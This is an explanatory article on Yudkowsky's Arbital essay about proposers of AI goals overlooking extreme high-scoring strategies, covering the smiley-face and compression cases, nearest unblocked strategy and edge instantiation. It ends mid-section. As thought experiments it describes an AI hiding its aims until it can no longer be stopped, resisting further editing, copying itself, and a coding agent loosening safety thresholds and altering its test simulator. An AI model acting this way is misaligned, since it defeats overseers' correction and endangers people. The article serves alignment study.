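# Missing the Weird Alternative: Yudkowsky's Warning About AI Strategies That People Fail to Foresee

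## The error the page describes

"Missing the weird alternative" is a short essay about a mistake people make when they propose a goal for a very capable AI. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote it for Arbital, a website whose founders hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. Much of the writing there was about mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are good to run. According to the announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project closed in 2017, and Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words on the site. By early 2025, the team behind the discussion site LessWrong had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages there, including this essay.

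Someone suggests that an AI should produce smiles. Happy people smile, so they picture the AI making people happy and conclude that the goal is good. They overlook that regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles than ordinary happiness does, and that turning all matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces would produce even more. In Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, Yudkowsky asks why people who think about AI would systematically overlook such options, and offers some guesses about the mind, for instance that we only search for solutions we would like.

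Yudkowsky leaves the argument that the strange options exist to a companion page, Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*. He sends unconvinced readers there first to avoid "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why opponents are wrong before showing that they are. He also hedges heavily, calling the historical cases "alleged" and labelling the explanations "arguendo". An unforeseen maximum is a fact about a goal, the options open to an AI and what one person happened to think of, whereas missing the weird alternative is a claim about people in general. That claim could be false even if unforeseen maxima were common.

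### The schema

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. U is the utility function that somebody proposes to give an AI, and V is the one that expresses what we value, by which we judge the result. A policy, written π, is a course of action open to an agent. Nobody knows for certain what a policy will lead to, so policies are compared by their expected scores. E[U | π] is the average U of the outcomes that might follow from π, weighted by their probability. The AI in the argument is a maximizer, which means it takes whichever policy has the highest expected U, regardless of V.

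The proposer begins with the policies that come to mind, a set called Π_N, and finds that one of them, π1, has the highest expected U. They also see that π1 is good by V, better than what we could expect without it. They infer that a U-maximizer will carry out π1, and that somebody should build one. The AI, however, searches a larger set, Π_M. That set contains π1, but it also contains a policy π0 that the proposer never considered, and π0 scores higher on U. LessWrong preserves the three lines of notation that state the problem:

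- argmax over π in Π_N of E[U | π] = π1
- argmax over π in Π_M of E[U | π] = π0
- E[V | π0] ≪ E[V | π1]

"Argmax" means the option at which a quantity is largest, and "≪" means "is far less than". The third line makes the situation dangerous. If π0 were an unexpected way of doing good, the proposer would be pleasantly surprised.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose that leaving the world alone scores 4 on U and 0 on V.

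| Policy for "produce smiles" | Did the proposer consider it? | U (smiles) | V (what we value) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Improve people's lives (π1) | Yes | 10 | +50 |
| Give everyone regular heroin | No | 15 | −60 |
| Turn all reachable matter into tiny smiley faces (π0) | No | 1,000,000 | −100 |

The proposer compares the first row with doing nothing and correctly concludes that the policy produces more smiles (10 against 4) and makes the world better (50 against 0). But the AI compares all the rows on U and chooses the last one. If the laws of physics ruled that out, it would choose the heroin policy, because 15 is more than 10, and even a score of 10.1 would be enough to beat the first row. The proposal assumes that nothing in Π_M scores above 10, which the proposer never checked. That is a claim about every policy the AI can find, so more examples of nice things that produce smiles don't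 support it.

The premise might still be true in a particular case. If an AI can do very little, the proposer may well have thought of everything that matters.

### Schmidhuber's compression goal

One of Yudkowsky's two cases is a talk on "compression progress" that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a technology conference in New York. The live blog in The New Atlantis' *Gregory Benford on living longer* (2009) covered the talk under the headline "Asking too much of 'compression'". According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed scoring an AI on how much its compression of sensory data improves over time. He reportedly said that no other goal would be better or more moral, and gave science and art as examples of what this goal would motivate.

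The idea behind the talk is easier to judge from Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, *Driven by Compression Progress*. Compressing data means using a regularity in it to rewrite it in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces many observations of falling apples with one short formula. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it perceives, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record, and receives a reward in proportion to the bits it saves. In a dark room the agent soon stops receiving rewards because it can't shorten the record any further, and it receives none for watching a screen of white noise because there is no regularity to find. It is rewarded when it finds data with a pattern it has yet to learn, and Schmidhuber argues that scientists and artists seek out such data too.

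In the question period, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with this goal would do better to build devices that pick a secret key at random, encrypt a very regular stream of 1s and 0s with it, and later reveal the key. Suppose, for example, that the stream is a million 1s and the key is 256 bits. Until the AI has the key, the encrypted stream looks like noise and takes about a million bits to store. Once it has the key, it can replace the stream with a short instruction to write a million 1s and encrypt them with that key. This saves nearly a million bits, and the AI can repeat the process with a new key, whereas it can discover the law of gravity only once. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large compression breakthrough, and every revealed key meets that definition.

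Steve Rayhawk raised a very similar objection in 2009, and the Google researcher Moshe Looks worked out when it holds. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a pseudorandom number generator that stretches a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2^n bits that looks random. Once the agent sees the seed, it can store the sequence in about n bits instead of about 2^n. The reward grows with n, so it can be as large as we like.

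But the trick fails if the agent counts only the length of its compression program and ignores the running time. A short program could try every possible seed against the opening of the sequence, so the sequence already has a compact description and revealing the seed adds nothing. If there is a small (logarithmic) penalty for running time, the seed brings a gain of at most about log n. Looks points out that Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed, and for those agents the objection stands. Looks suggests weighting compression by the importance of the data, so that books and faces earn credit and such sequences earn none. This amounts to writing part of V into U by hand.

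The technical point is good, but it is harder to say whether Schmidhuber made the mistake that Yudkowsky describes. The only written account of their exchange is Yudkowsky's, and it includes no answer from Schmidhuber. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of the talks, has a recording of Schmidhuber's but no transcript. The paper is also more modest than the proposal in Arbital's account. In the paper, curiosity is a drive that helps an agent when other rewards are rare, and Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve "externally given problems". An agent that added the two rewards together might still prefer the encryption machine if its other reward were small enough. But the error is clear only if curiosity is proposed as the best and most moral goal for an AI, rather than as a useful drive.

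Schmidhuber later answered questions about the dangers of AI in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, but he did not address the encryption problem. He wrote that attempts to make sure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed" and that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good. He has kept working on compression progress. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats it as a way to identify which tasks or data have potential for further learning, which is a narrower use than making it an AI's whole purpose.

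### Smiling faces

The other case is the smile example itself, which is less exaggerated than it sounds. Arbital attributes it to two authors who wanted to teach an AI which events are good by training it on pictures or video of smiling faces. One is J. Storrs Hall, in his book *Beyond AI*. Yudkowsky describes Hall's proposal in a single line, without quoting him or including a reply, so it adds little evidence. Arbital doesn't name the other author, saying only that they have since changed their mind, but this is plainly Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard's side of the argument survives in full.

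In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed starting with simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that our happiness would reward them and our unhappiness would punish them. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth. Hibbard did look for bad ways of satisfying the goal, and warned that a machine that maximized average human happiness might let unhappy people die or cause their deaths. This doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's impression that people who miss the weird alternative seem not to have searched at all, since Hibbard searched but stopped too early.

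Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd, and the two argued about it on a mailing list in June 2006. Hibbard thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human emotion better than any person and that no molecular smiley would fool. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario inconsistent because it requires a machine smart enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

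Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy but sorting them as we would is hard. He imagined a training set with three human smiles marked as good and twelve other items, including dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. Later the AI encounters smiley faces, galaxies and nanofactories, which are all new to it. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts smiley faces both fit all fifteen training examples, and greater intelligence does not by itself lead the AI to the rule we had in mind. Hibbard had by then switched to a design in which human agreement would teach the AI what happiness is. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, with the AI making tiny speakers that chirp approval instead of tiny smiles.

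Hibbard conceded the point about wording but kept his main argument. He argued that people overwhelmingly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human, and that an AI rewarded for matching the human consensus will learn to match it. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the AI's idea of "matching the consensus" will carry over to objects unlike anything in its training, which was the point in dispute. In the same message, Hibbard dropped the 2001 plan to hard-wire emotion recognition and proposed that the AI keep learning it.

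Hibbard changed his mind more fully six years later. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), he acknowledged an error in three of his publications between 2001 and 2008: the AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and called it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

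Hibbard's correction fits the schema better than Yudkowsky's smiley-face example does. In Hibbard's case, U is the satisfaction that the AI recognizes in people, π1 is to serve them well, and π0 is to alter them until they are easy to satisfy. Even if the AI recognizes satisfaction perfectly, π0 still achieves more U, whereas the smiley-face example requires the AI to first learn the wrong idea of a smile. Hibbard's correction is also the best evidence that real proposers make this error, since he reports it himself.

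### Context disasters

The AI itself can also lack an option. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes AIs that behave well while they are weak and badly once they are strong. The LessWrong team, introducing the page, noted that this would now be called "misgeneralization". In the simplest case, the AI's goal stays the same and only its options grow. A young AI that wants smiles can get them only by doing its work well, which pleases its programmers. Later it gains the means to administer heroin, and the same goal leads to a different policy.

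During development, the AI chooses from a small set Π_L, which lies inside Π_M and does not contain π0. The mathematics is the same as before, except that the options available in development replace the ones the proposer imagined. In a context disaster, people are falsely confident because they have watched the AI behave nicely and expect it to continue, whereas with an unforeseen maximum, somebody has reasoned in advance that U would lead to nice behaviour. The expectation that nice behaviour will continue can be wrong even when nobody wrote U down and the AI picked up its goal from training.

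Either error can occur without the other. A programmer might foresee the bad option, and even know every row of the table above, but still release the AI because it behaved well during months of tests in which it had no access to heroin. Conversely, an AI that could make molecular smiley faces from its first day would have no period of good behaviour that could mislead its makers. Yudkowsky distinguishes a third possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which the AI already knows during development that it will later want something its programmers would reject, and behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

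Yudkowsky also writes on Arbital that he would worry less about context disasters if he had not seen what look like clear cases of researchers overlooking an unforeseen maximum on paper. Hibbard's case supports that worry well. Schmidhuber's supports it less well because his side of the conversation is missing.

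## Why people might overlook the option

Yudkowsky suspects that people who propose goals for an AI tend to overlook the options they would hate, and that many of them resist when somebody points one out. On Arbital he makes five guesses about the cause. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on two of them, that people search only among options they like and that they search only among familiar ones. There is less evidence on the other three.

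### Looking among the options we like

If a jar is stuck, you might run hot water over the lid or ask someone stronger to open it, but using dynamite wouldn't occur to you. Yudkowsky guesses that people look for ways to achieve a goal among the options they would like, even when the goal is someone else's. He uses W for what we intuitively want, which is related to V but may not match it. Tiny smiley faces rank so low on W that a person who asks how an AI would produce smiles never thinks of them.

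Yudkowsky had already made this argument about biologists in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, because groups that did so would outlast groups that didn't. About a decade after the controversy, Michael J. Wade created the conditions for such selection in a laboratory by repeatedly picking insect populations with few adults. The adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restraining their breeding. If U is a small adult population, the restraint that biologists expected was π1 and the cannibalism that selection produced was π0.

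In the 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that a tribe short of food might agree on one child per couple, but it wouldn't occur to its members to have as many children as possible and eat each other's daughters. One reader objected at the time that people short of resources have often done something comparably ugly, by enslaving their neighbours and stopping them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that the claim was about what had occurred to the group selectionists, not about whether any human could think of cannibalism.

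The insect case is closer to the AI question than most laboratory work on human choice, because the biologists were predicting a process that had no human tastes. But it is only one case, and Yudkowsky infers what the biologists were thinking from the fact that they were wrong.

Yudkowsky points out that chess is a problem for the guess that we can search only among options we like. A good player looks for the opponent's strongest reply, which is the move the player would least like to see. His answer is that taking the opponent's perspective may require a deliberate step, which someone with warm feelings about an AI may skip. We may also be bad at taking some perspectives. We can easily imagine an opponent who wants us to lose, or an AI that kills us because it hates us, but we have no natural feel for what an agent that wants microscopic smiley faces would do, because our ancestors never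 had to deal with one.

This answer preserves the guess only in a weaker form. People can find options they dislike, as Hibbard did at least once when he foresaw that a machine might let unhappy people die. The question is when they bother to look for such options and how far they get.

### Looking among familiar options

Yudkowsky next guesses that we don't look for strange options unless we make an effort. An option is strange, in his sense, if it breaks a generalization we have absorbed without ever stating it, such as "most problems are not solved with tiny molecular things". Research on other kinds of search fits this guess. According to *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, people facing a very large number of possibilities tend to reuse ones they have considered before or recombine them into new ones. Recombination could in principle produce the molecular smiley face, since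 "very small" and "smiley face" are both ordinary ideas, but a person would need some reason to combine them.

The options in Yudkowsky's examples are often both strange and unpleasant, so it is hard to tell which quality makes people overlook them. Heroin is a bad way of producing smiles but a familiar one, so people should miss it if dislike is the obstacle and think of it if strangeness is. The encryption machine in the Schmidhuber case is strange but not repulsive, so if Schmidhuber did miss it, strangeness is the better explanation.

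### Experiments on what comes to mind

Before people make a choice, a few options come to mind, which psychologists call the consideration set. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, reports nine experiments with 3,972 people on where those options come from. In one, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed every food that had crossed their minds, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the restrictions.

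Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking, but only 49% were above it for suitability. Of the foods people finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability. People chose well among the foods they thought of, but those were largely foods they usually enjoy.

Another experiment comes closer to serving somebody else's goal. Participants planned a meal for a friend on crutches who had similar restrictions, knowing they would not eat any of it. Their general liking for a food still predicted whether it came to mind about three times as strongly as its suitability did. This is suggestive, but my friend often likes the foods I like, so thinking of those first is a reasonable start. This shortcut would be useless if the other agent's tastes had nothing to do with mine.

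Morris and colleagues also asked people which meal they would least want someone to cook for them. Liked foods came to mind during this search over six times as often as disliked foods did during a search for the best meal. This could be because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike, so the researchers repeated the test with months, each of which had earned participants a different number of points. They found the same pattern, but call the result preliminary. In related experiments, high-scoring months came to mind more often even after the scores had stopped mattering, but so did the very lowest-scoring ones.

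This way of thinking usually works well. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that an agent did best by examining only 2 to 12 that had worked well in the past, provided that past value was an imperfect guide to the present. But the agent sometimes misses the best option when circumstances are unusual.

Moral disapproval can lead people to overlook an option, not just rank it lower. Phillips and Cushman found in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017) that adults often treat immoral acts as if they were impossible. Phillips gives the example of Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and asks whether he could hail a taxi, teleport, or sneak onto public transport. Half the participants had to answer such questions within 1.5 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. According to the Harvard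 Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), those with time to think called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those who had to answer quickly called as many as half impossible. Watkins and Brandt replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war* (2019).

Someone who proposes a goal for an AI has far longer than 1.5 seconds, so most of the effect may wear off. Cushman also wondered whether assuming that nobody can do anything immoral would be a "horrible blind spot". In Neuroscience News' *The Impossibility of Immorality*, Phillips and Cushman suggest what might explain the result. People may have a restricted way of thinking about what they and those close to them could do, and another way that lets them contemplate bad behaviour in others. This is very close to Yudkowsky's answer about chess, because a proposer who thinks of the AI as a friend would be thinking in the restricted way.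 The experiment did not test this explanation.

Goodness and familiarity may also jointly affect which options come to mind. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) told 400 people about an invented hobby called "flubbing". Participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount, and then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 34 minutes when flubbing was unhealthy and 60 when it was healthy. The product of an amount's frequency and its goodness predicted the answers better than their sum.

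Suppose an option is a hundredth as common as the usual ones and a hundredth as good. If the two factors multiply, it will come to mind only a ten-thousandth as often. This would affect π0, which is typically both unheard of and awful. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) similarly concluded from research across the cognitive sciences that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

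Other results are evidence against the idea that people simply think of good options first. *What comes to mind?* (Mills and Phillips, 2022) points out that people asked to think of crimes will probably think of murder before jaywalking. Mills and Phillips had people list members of seven categories, from vegetables to zoo animals, and measured which features made an item likely to appear. The best predictors were the features that people found easy to search by (a correlation of about 0.6), and these were often unrelated to value or even opposed to it. Dangerous zoo animals came to mind more readily than harmless ones. In later work, covered in Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), participants had to choose one zoo animal to show to children who were frightened of large animals. They still thought of large, dangerous animals first, and then settled on a cute one.

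On this account, likeable foods come to mind because likeability is an important feature of food. The same may be true of "ways to make people smile", which typically include jokes and presents. People overlook heroin because it is a poor example of the category. Asking about "ways an AI could go wrong" would make them search a different category, though they may still think of the robots in films before they think of tiny smiley faces.

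People can also redirect their search when they have a reason to. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, gave participants a puzzle and six pieces that might fit it. Larger pieces were potentially worth more, but participants had to rotate a piece mentally to find out whether it fitted. At first they focused on the pieces that looked valuable. When the researchers changed the problem to make it worthwhile to examine the pieces that looked bad, participants examined those instead. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid the error, but all six pieces were on the screen, so participants didn't have to think of any options themselves.

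None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's prediction. Participants chose meals, solved puzzles, named familiar things or judged what ordinary people could do. A direct test would give people an unfamiliar scoring rule, ask what an agent that cared only about the score would do, and compare their answers with the highest-scoring policies. The existing work makes it plausible that people would do badly on such a test, and gives more support to familiarity as a cause than to liking alone.

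### Mistaking a good way for the best way

A proposer may also stop after showing that π1 raises U, without realizing that π1 must also beat every other policy. Yudkowsky adds that people may picture the AI as wanting U the way a person wants to pursue a hobby when nothing more important comes up. An agent like that might produce a reasonable number of smiles and then stop, but a maximizer would keep going because it has nothing more important to do than increase U.

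There is indirect evidence that people stop thinking early. In the four studies of *Side effects may include*, people evaluated about 500 policies and then listed their consequences, both good and bad. Afterwards they rated the policies significantly lower. Their ratings did not drop if they only evaluated the policies again or thought about how to implement them. People already knew about the drawbacks but hadn't used that knowledge until they were asked to list consequences. However, they were considering policies they had been given, and finding an alternative policy is a further step.

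### Arguing for the option that suits us

If people had simply not thought of π0, they should change their minds quickly when they hear about it, but Yudkowsky says they resist more than this. Part of the resistance is ordinary reluctance to lose an argument, but he suspects it also comes from a habit, learned in office and tribal politics, of claiming that what we want also serves the other person's goals. For example, an employee who wants a raise tells the boss that it will make the project more efficient, because "I like money" is a poor argument. Someone who does this on behalf of an AI will look for reasons why π1 is best for U, treat π0 as an opposing position to defeat, and see no point in looking for further options.

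In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky goes further and proposes that we evolved to believe such arguments honestly, because honest belief makes us more persuasive. Some readers of the 2008 post doubted this, including Michael Vassar, who wrote that most people detect lies only about as well as chance, according to research on deception. If so, a liar gains little by sincerely believing the lie. The simpler claim that people look harder for arguments on their own side doesn't depend on this evolutionary explanation.

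Resistance to an idea is weak evidence of bias, because people also resist when they have an objection. Hibbard, for instance, had a specific argument against the smiley-face example.

The last guess concerns goals that sound too good to criticize, which Yudkowsky calls the "apple pie problem". Someone proposes that an AI needs only one goal, such as democracy, freedom or apple pie. Saying that the goal isn't enough can sound like an attack on it, so its supporters defend it. But you can love apple pie and still doubt that an agent that maximizes only apple pie would be beneficial, because you think a universe containing nothing else would be a waste.

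People who love apple pie don't knock down hospitals to make room for bakeries, because they also care about hospitals. They may reject the option so easily that they don't notice the role of their other values, and may attribute the choice to their love of apple pie. This guess follows partly from the idea that people search among options they like. Yudkowsky offers no case or experiment to show how often this happens.

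### Explaining other people's mistakes

These explanations are a theory of why other people are wrong, and such theories are easy to abuse. Arbital banned every author from Bulverism, which is explaining why people hold a belief without first showing that it is wrong. Authors could speculate about why people believed something only after arguing against it or linking to a page that did. For example, an author who wanted to discuss why people believe in UFOs should first link to the argument that there are none. Authors also had to label such speculation each time. The label could make the page less snappy and less fun to read, which was intended.

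The essay follows the rule, which protects readers who have not yet seen the argument for unforeseen maxima. The rule does less for readers who have seen the argument and disagree, because the guess about political instincts can also be used to dismiss their disagreement. Some researchers reject the premise for reasons unrelated to any of these biases.

People can also use this method against Yudkowsky. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that one can name a bias behind either side of almost any question. Supporters of a moon colony can be accused of watching too much science fiction, and its opponents of being afraid of technology. Someone could likewise say that Yudkowsky has spent so long thinking about AI catastrophes that they come to mind too easily. The finding about dangerous zoo animals would even lend this some support,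 but even if he were biased, that would not affect whether molecular smiley faces score higher than happy people.

Alexander thinks it is fair to mention a bias if it is surprising, if you can measure it, or if there is a less biased source to turn to. Yudkowsky's guesses do poorly on the second test, because nobody has counted how often proposers miss such options or compared them with people who have no proposal to defend. Alexander thinks bias arguments are most valuable when people apply them to themselves, and Yudkowsky's guesses are much more useful that way.

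### Checking a goal of your own

If you want an AI to keep a hospital's waiting list as short as possible, you might expect it to schedule operations more efficiently. To justify that expectation, you would need to show that no other policy open to the AI would shorten the list more. The fact that better scheduling shortens the list does not show this.

People can find bad options when they have a reason to look, so it helps to make finding them the task. One way is to imagine being paid for every name that disappears from a patient waiting list, without caring about anyone's health. Someone in that position could delete names, turn patients away or let them die. These ideas are nasty but fairly ordinary, so a second search should look for strange ones by taking something the goal leaves open, such as who counts as a patient or what counts as waiting, and pushing it to an extreme. This should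 be done slowly, because people in a hurry dismiss more acts as impossible. Listing the consequences of the preferred policy, including the good ones, is also worthwhile.

When someone else suggests an option, it helps to work out how it scores on U before asking whether it is any good. Arbital recommends noticing whether you instinctively dislike or doubt every alternative anyone offers. If you do, someone with no stake in the proposal should continue the search.

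Checking for overlooked options and finding none is only mildly reassuring, because you may miss the same option twice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that most experienced AI developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. It recommends testing a new objective repeatedly and continuing to distrust it even after extensive experiments.

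## Why the best-scoring option is extreme and hard to forbid

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Edge instantiation* that on many kinds of problem, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme of the range of possibilities. He calls this edge instantiation. By this argument, an AI with the goal of producing smiles wouldn't end up somewhere in the middle, even though most of the many things that count as producing smiles are neither wonderful nor horrifying.

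### Making smaller faces

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained why the best-scoring option is often extreme in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a goal depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimizes it will often push the other features to extreme values, and we may care about one of those features.

Suppose an AI has one cubic metre of plastic to make into faces, and each face uses a volume of about its width cubed. At a width of 10 cm, the plastic makes 1,000 faces. At 10 nanometres, about the width of an antibody, it makes 10^24. Reducing the width by a factor of 10^7 increases the count by a factor of 10^21. The goal depends on the number of faces, not their size, so the AI makes them as small as it can.

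The AI chooses the tiniest smiling faces because making them smaller lets it make more of them, which raises its score. Ambiguity alone would not produce this result, since an AI choosing at random from everything that resembles a smiling face might well choose one of normal size. The AI has no reason to change a feature that doesn't affect the score, such as the colour of the plastic.

The post *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that an agent is likely to push free variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. Uncertainty might well keep an AI from choosing the most extreme option. If it doubted that anything 10 nanometres wide would count as a face, it might make faces a thousandth of a millimetre wide instead. But that would still yield 10^15 times as many faces as a width of 10 cm, and the outcome would be no better for us.

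### Forbidding one strategy at a time

Suppose we add a rule that no face may be under 1 cm wide. The AI makes a million faces, each exactly 1 cm wide, because wider faces would mean fewer of them. The rule raises the minimum size but still gives the AI no reason to prefer a face of normal size. And if the rule covers only width and height, the AI can make the faces flat. The same plastic yields 10^12 faces that are 1 cm across and 10 nanometres thick.

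Yudkowsky describes this pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When people forbid or penalize an option, the agent's next choice may be the most similar option that escapes the penalty. His main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but after its programmers make it more powerful, it plans to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it plans to research a new one. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying humans to do it, and running an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily.

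The programmers block that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. It then becomes capable enough to prevent any further editing, and notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates. The programmers are very lucky to see the earlier plans before the AI carries them out, while they can still change its goal. The story is a thought experiment and doesn't show that any AI would behave this way, but Yudkowsky lists three conditions under which he would expect the pattern.

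The first condition is that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some similar way. The happiness that made heroin attractive to it will also make cocaine attractive. The second condition is that the domain is too rich for us to describe every relevant alternative. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because if we forbid an agent to play in the centre, we can check the other eight squares and be sure that none of them serves almost the same purpose.

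Chess is far too rich for that, but it fails the third condition, that we can't specify exactly what we value. A chess program can have an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its definition of good play. Yudkowsky adds that a very bad early program might have kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers had forbidden that, it might have moved the queen to the left edge instead.

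People sometimes do the same with laws. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a very similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the law. Yudkowsky grants that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for a mathematical algorithm, but they show that the pattern can occur in practice.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI may be unable to learn "make people happy, but not in a weird way" from a few examples, because short words can stand for complicated things. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. "Weird" and "bad" may be similar, in which case a handful of forbidden examples would leave most of the boundary unspecified.

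Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They also derive a minimum for how much information a designer would have to supply before a very capable agent could safely pursue a fixed goal that scores outcomes. This minimum is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks, since any given one will probably prove unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome would take terabytes, and that perhaps millions or billions of outcomes would be needed.

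These figures depend heavily on how well the agent can generalize. In the main theorem, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and they argue that the requirement would still be enormous. An agent that could also generalize between groups might need far less, but they leave that case to future work.

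### Goals that only ask for enough

Not asking for as much as possible may reduce the danger without removing it. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's remark is less clearly true when a goal only requires variables to reach plausible values, but as the title indicates, making a result more certain can also be dangerous.

Arbital uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to show why the best-scoring option is extreme and hard to forbid. You tell an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If its score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so it floods the workplace. If you forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines within that limit, and they flood the workplace.

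Suppose an AI scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Pouring in four buckets and shutting down gives a probability of 99.9%. But a machine might break, or someone might remove some water, so the AI could build many copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron. That raises the probability to 99.99%, and a maximizer chooses it because 0.9999 is greater than 0.999. A penalty of only 0.001 for flooding would reverse the choice, but someone would have to think of flooding in advance to include it.

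We could instead build a satisficer, an economists' term for an agent that accepts any good enough plan, here one with an expected score of at least 0.999. This agent has no reason to prefer the flood, but the flood also passes the test, so the outcome depends on how the agent comes up with plans. Yudkowsky imagines that one of its components happens to suggest the flood because it is trying to save disk space. The agent might also decide that building a maximizer is a good enough way to fill the cauldron. A satisficer could therefore flood the room, though this is a weaker conclusion than the one about maximizers.

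### Maxima that are not weird

Edge instantiation is a claim about where the highest score lies, and nearest unblocked strategy is about what an agent does after a patch. Missing the weird alternative is a mistake by the person predicting the agent's behavior. A proposer who foresees the microscopic faces has avoided that mistake, even though the best-scoring option is still extreme.

One reader on Arbital asked whether an unforeseen maximum differs from edge instantiation. Yudkowsky classifies edge instantiation as a special case of unforeseen maximum, so some unforeseen maxima should lie nowhere near an edge. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning just one of them,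 and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The AI's values are the same except that it gives the crash a 1. It therefore sets both switches to "turn" and crashes the trains, although that setting is not extreme.

Anyone could check all four settings, so no one has to be surprised. But each extra switch doubles the number of settings, and 30 switches give more than a billion.

Marklund and colleagues describe a more realistic hypothetical case. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A dishonest engineer might do the same, and someone looking only for bizarre outcomes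 could easily miss it.

An agent can even go wrong by doing something we approve of. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that has to pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and is followed by a thousand steps that earn nothing, and the designers mistakenly give 5 points for each step in the intermediate state. The agent averages about 0.1 points per step if it goes to the goal and 5 if it stays in the intermediate state, so it never reaches the goal. These numbers are invented, but the paper proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment.

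### What happens to things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known formal version of Russell's observation. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Every attribute uses resources, so they can't all be high at once, and each has a lowest possible level. The AI's goal includes only some of the attributes.

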